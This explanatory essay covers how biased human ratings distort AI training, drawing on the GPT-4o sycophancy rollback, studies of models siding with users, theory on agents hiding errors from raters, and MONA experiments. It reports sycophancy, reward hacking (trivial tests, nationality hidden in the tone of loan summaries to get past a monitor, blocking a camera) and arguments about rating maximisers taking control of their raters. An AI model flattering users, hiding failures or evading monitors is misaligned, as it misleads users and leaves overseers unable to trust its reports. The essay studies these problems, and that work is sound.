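Suppose a language model writes several answers to a question and a developer keeps the one that raters score highest. On average, 99 answers in 100 are honest. They are worth 5, 6 or 7 points with equal probability, and raters score them correctly. The remaining one is fluent but wrong. It is worth 2, and raters give it a 10. The result depends on how many answers the developer can choose from:

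| Number of answers | Average rating of the winner | Average true worth of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Choosing the top-rated of a few answers helps, because it mostly picks out the better honest answers. But among 100 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one is fluent and wrong, and such an answer always gets the top rating. The top-rated answer is then worse on average than one picked at random, even though raters judge 99% of answers correctly.

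Reinforcement learning can have the same effect, since it makes a rare answer more common each time that answer scores well. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues, who found that as they optimised a policy harder against a reward model, its performance by a more trusted standard similarly rose and then fell.

Random rating errors do less damage than the errors in the table, which always favour one kind of answer that a model can learn to produce. Suppose each rating is an answer's true worth plus a random error, and the two are independent and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top-rated of 100 answers would then score about 3.5 points above the average, and its true worth would be about 1.8 points above the average.

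### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to flatter and agree is usually called "sycophancy". OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

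OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a fuller account. During reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

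Adding a thumbs-up or thumbs-down signal can make a system favor flattery even if the main training signal stays the same. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs score has a weight of 0.2, the frank answer has the higher total, 9 to 7.8. If the weight is 0.6, the flattering answer has the higher total, 11.4 to 11.

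Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky. The case against thumbs-down data is weaker, since OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people may also give one when an answer is correct but unwelcome.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These are much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, so the trial was unlikely to reveal a bias in that signal. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the response from users was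 positive.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. It then restored the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and let some volunteers try models earlier. It also promised to block a release over problems with personality or honesty, even when user trials looked good. In training, it planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

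### How often do models take the user's side?

Sycophancy was not limited to one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do:

| What the models responded to | Endorsement by people | Endorsement by models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for general advice | 39% | "48% more" than people |
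| 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions | – | 47% |

The figure is 0% because the researchers chose only posts whose author the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. The models still sided with the author about half the time.

The paper's headline figure is that models endorse users' actions 49% more often than people do. This looks like the average of 48, 51 and 47, but the 47 is the models' own endorsement rate, not a comparison with people. The 48, for advice requests, is probably a difference in percentage points, which would mean models endorsed 87% of the actions. If it is a relative increase, they endorsed about 58%. The rates for advice requests and harmful actions also exclude answers that did not clearly take a side. For a typical model, that left only about 29% of answers to the advice requests and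 22% of answers about harmful actions.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how people react to such answers, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. On a 7-point scale, those who talked to the agreeable model ended up about 1 point more convinced that they were right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher. In the other two experiments, which used written scenarios, participants rated the quality of the agreeable answers 0.64 and 0.90 points higher. People also trusted the agreeable models more, were more willing to use them again, and often described them as "objective" or "fair".

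The scenarios provide the clearest evidence that raters err in a predictable direction, because nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts. Participants imagined being someone whom the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, and still gave higher ratings to answers that told them they were in the right. The only alternative to agreement was disapproval, so people might have rated a tactful, neutral answer just as highly. The researchers also did not train a model on these ratings. The experiments therefore show that training on such ratings would reward agreement, but not how agreeable a model would become.

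### Raters who see only part of what happened

People can read all of a flattering answer, but a person who judges a software agent may see only a log of its work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a rater considers everything that could have produced the log, weights each possibility by how likely it seems, and judges the log by the average return. An algorithm that ignores the rater's limited view treats this estimate as the true return and looks for the policy with the highest estimate.

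In one example, an agent has to install drivers and then the software that needs them. The attempt may fail, and a failure that appears in the log has a value of −5. The agent can also add a command that hides error messages, which makes a failed attempt look the same as no attempt. A hidden failure is worse for the user because they can't fix it, so suppose it has a value of −6. No attempt has a value of 0.

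If the rater sees no message about the software and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, they would estimate the log's value as 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. This is much better than −5, so training favours hiding errors. Even a rater who thinks a hidden failure is 80% likely would estimate −4.8. Training stops favouring hidden errors only when the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 5/6, or about 83%.

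A very suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose the installation is so unlikely to succeed that the agent should stop after installing the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure would value an honest stop at −5.4. The agent then does better by making a pointless attempt and leaving the failure visible in the log.

Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflating, because it makes raters overestimate the result more than they otherwise would. They call the second overjustification, because the agent gives up some real value to stop raters underestimating the result. They prove that if the policy these raters favour is not truly the best one, it shows at least one of these faults compared with the best policy. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

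None of this requires the agent to intend to deceive. In the model, raters' suspicions stay fixed during training, but real raters who discovered one hidden error would probably become more suspicious. If they knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, their estimates would be correct on average.

### Modelling what the rater believes

If an algorithm had information about what a rater believed had happened, it could apply the rating to that belief instead of to the actual events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that seemed on video to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. The raters' praise was still good evidence that they wanted the robot to grasp the ball.

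Lang and Forré describe an attempt by its features, such as how fully the hand grasps the ball. They assume that a rater multiplies the value of each feature by the degree to which they believe it is present, then adds the results to get a rating. If the rater believes that the hand has grasped the ball to a degree of 0.9, notices nothing else that matters, and gives a 9, then a full grasp must be worth 10. The hand did not actually grasp the ball at all, so the algorithm gives this attempt 0 and would give a real, full grasp 10.

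The correction works only if raters' beliefs vary enough to separate the features. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. An algorithm can therefore learn only the average value of the two kinds of success, however many ratings of these logs it receives. Lang and colleagues show that it could wrongly conclude that success with hidden errors is extremely valuable, as long as it lowered its estimate for ordinary success enough to keep the average the same.

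The method also requires a description of what raters believe, which nobody has. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in this description lead to only small errors in the inferred return when the ratings leave no ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal features of a large AI model could stand in for the features people use, but they call this proposal preliminary, and their paper is theoretical.

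### Is maximising biased ratings fatal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a system which perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people who give them. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is a dialogue in which Eli Tyre questions this argument and John Wentworth defends it. With a last step taken from Wentworth's examples, it runs as follows:

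1. Human raters make systematic errors that a good model can predict.
2. The best prediction of their ratings therefore includes the errors, and gives high scores to situations that mislead them. More accurate learning copies the errors more faithfully.
3. A system that maximises ratings seeks out the highest-scoring situations, including those where raters are most wrong.
4. A powerful enough system can create situations that raters never considered, such as controlling what they see or forcing them to press the approval button. These can score higher than anything people actually want.

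Tyre asks why a slightly inaccurate reward should be catastrophic. Wentworth answers that a slight error is harmless if it is slight everywhere, but that the danger comes from situations where ratings are wildly wrong, because a system that maximises ratings will look for those situations. He adds that ratings are a poor measure even in ordinary life, since people often misremember how happy they felt during an activity.

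Tyre also suggests that a vast number of examples might teach a system what happiness is. Wentworth agrees that the system would probably have a roughly human concept of happiness, but doubts that it would pursue happiness. Whenever making people happy and getting high ratings require different actions during training, the action that gets high ratings earns more reward, so training favours the pursuit of ratings.

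Tyre objects that training would also punish any attempt to take control of the raters. Wentworth replies that a system pursuing ratings would behave well in a simulated test, because the real raters are watching and would mark it down for misbehaving. Outside the test, the same goal could lead it to take control of the real raters.

Tyre remains partly unconvinced. A system may learn simple rules such as "don't hurt people" early on, before it understands how the ratings work, and might keep them. It may also work more like a collection of habits than like a planner with a single goal, which is how Tyre suspects GPT-4 worked. Wentworth answers that a general intelligence has to rely mostly on planning. Tyre accepts that narrow habits would not cover every dangerous situation, but expects advanced AI to be surprising in ways that do not follow from such arguments.

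In a comment, a researcher who had proved theorems on this with Drake Thomas objects that extreme selection does not always end badly. If a rating is the sum of true worth and error, and very high worth is more common than very large error, choosing ever higher ratings also leads to ever higher worth. The bell-curve example behaves this way too. Another commenter replies that this assumes worth and error are independent, but a rating that matches people's wishes in familiar situations may be unrelated to them in new ones. Worth and error are not independent in the case of the fluent, wrong answers, because the largest errors occur where true worth is lowest. The researcher concedes that independence is an extremely strong assumption.

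There is good evidence that human raters make predictable errors, and an accurate model of their ratings will reproduce those errors. People disagree mostly about what training produces. Yudkowsky's claim concerns a perfect maximiser of ratings, and Wentworth notes that it leaves open whether training would create one. The GPT-4o update was a mild case of the problem, since people noticed the fault within days and OpenAI could reverse it. That is reassuring only about faults people can see, in systems they can still switch off.

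### Do finer grades help or harm?

Finer grades convey more about what raters want, but they also pass on more of the raters' errors. Suppose a frank answer deserves an 8 and gets one, while a flattering answer deserves a 6 and gets a 9. A rater who can only choose between "good" and "bad" may label both answers "good", in which case training favors neither. With scores, the flattering answer earns one point more than the frank one, so training favors flattery. But the binary label would also hide the difference between a frank answer worth 8 and a dull one worth 6, and the model should learn that difference.

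A coarse scale offers little protection once many people use it. If 85% of people approve of the frank answer and 92% approve of the flattering one, the flattering answer still gets the higher average. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update were binary. In the theory of Lang and colleagues, unlimited two-way comparisons are already enough to work out how much better raters believe one log is than another. Grades that express the same beliefs would lead to the same flawed policy, probably from fewer judgements.

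Grades can have more effect when the algorithm gives strong preferences extra weight. This helps if raters feel most strongly about serious matters, such as a dangerous error in a medical answer, but does harm if they most strongly approve of answers that flatter them or hide a failure. Cheng and colleagues found that people gave higher quality ratings to personal advice that agreed with them, which suggests that grades would reward agreement in such advice.

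Grading each quality separately could expose the problem, since a developer might notice that answers are becoming more pleasant but not more accurate. But raters would have to distinguish the two qualities, and the people who called agreeable models "objective" may not have done so.

### Approval before the results are known

A designer can also limit what a system gains by influencing later ratings. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes a 2014 proposal by Paul Christiano, in which an agent estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Like TAMER, the agent considers only the rating of the next action. It would therefore gain nothing by making the person easier to please later, unless the person approved of the action that did so.

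This depends on Arthur predicting Hugh correctly in unfamiliar situations. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano reports Yudkowsky's objection that a system that predicts human approval might infer that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, get the quantity wrong, and end up killing its users.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". For each step, the system receives any immediate reward plus an approval score, which expresses how useful the overseer expects the step to be later. Training maximises this sum instead of the return:

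r₀ + approval of this step

The overseer judges each step by its expected consequences, but training does not reward the step for what happens afterwards. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way the designer would not want. It can work even when the overseer fails to recognise the trick, because the steps that set it up get no credit for the reward that comes later.

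Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer scored the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its code scored well but failed when run on better tests that the model had not seen. With MONA, the model scored lower during training, but its code did better on the unseen tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which makes the setting less natural.

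Another model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to grant the loan using only the new text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrite. For an applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, it described the finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh but stressed how little money was left when the applicant was English. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality did not catch this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

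In the third setting, an agent had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push in two and collect a second point. According to Heath, the published results for a neural network show that the agent did this in 91.5% of cases with ordinary reinforcement learning and in none with MONA. The MONA agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

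### What advance approval costs

The approval must not depend on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by changing the scoring so that a loan summary earned approval if a separate, fixed model made the correct decision from it. The trained model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this led the fixed model to the decisions that earned approval.

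An overseer can instead predict how useful a step will be, without seeing the result. This is safer but limits the system to steps whose value the overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant, so MONA would probably not have learned it. The researchers do not recommend the method for 2025 systems, whose mistakes they considered easier to detect and less dangerous.

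Good approval may also be hard to automate. Heath replaced the ideal approval scores in the camera task with scores from a trained model. The best run showed no reward hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may have needed more training. Because the agent rarely completed the task, the lack of reward hacking is little evidence that the method is safe.

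MONA does not prevent flattery, because it still rewards anything that makes the current step look better to the overseer, and a single answer can do that by agreeing with the user. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proposal by Liang and colleagues (2025) to reduce flattery by showing raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they judge it. A rater who sees bad advice end a friendship in the simulation may stop approving of it. But making approval depend on consequences can bring back multi-step reward hacking, as it did with the loans. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer to keep approval independent of results and deal with flattery in other ways, such as better help for people judging a single answer.
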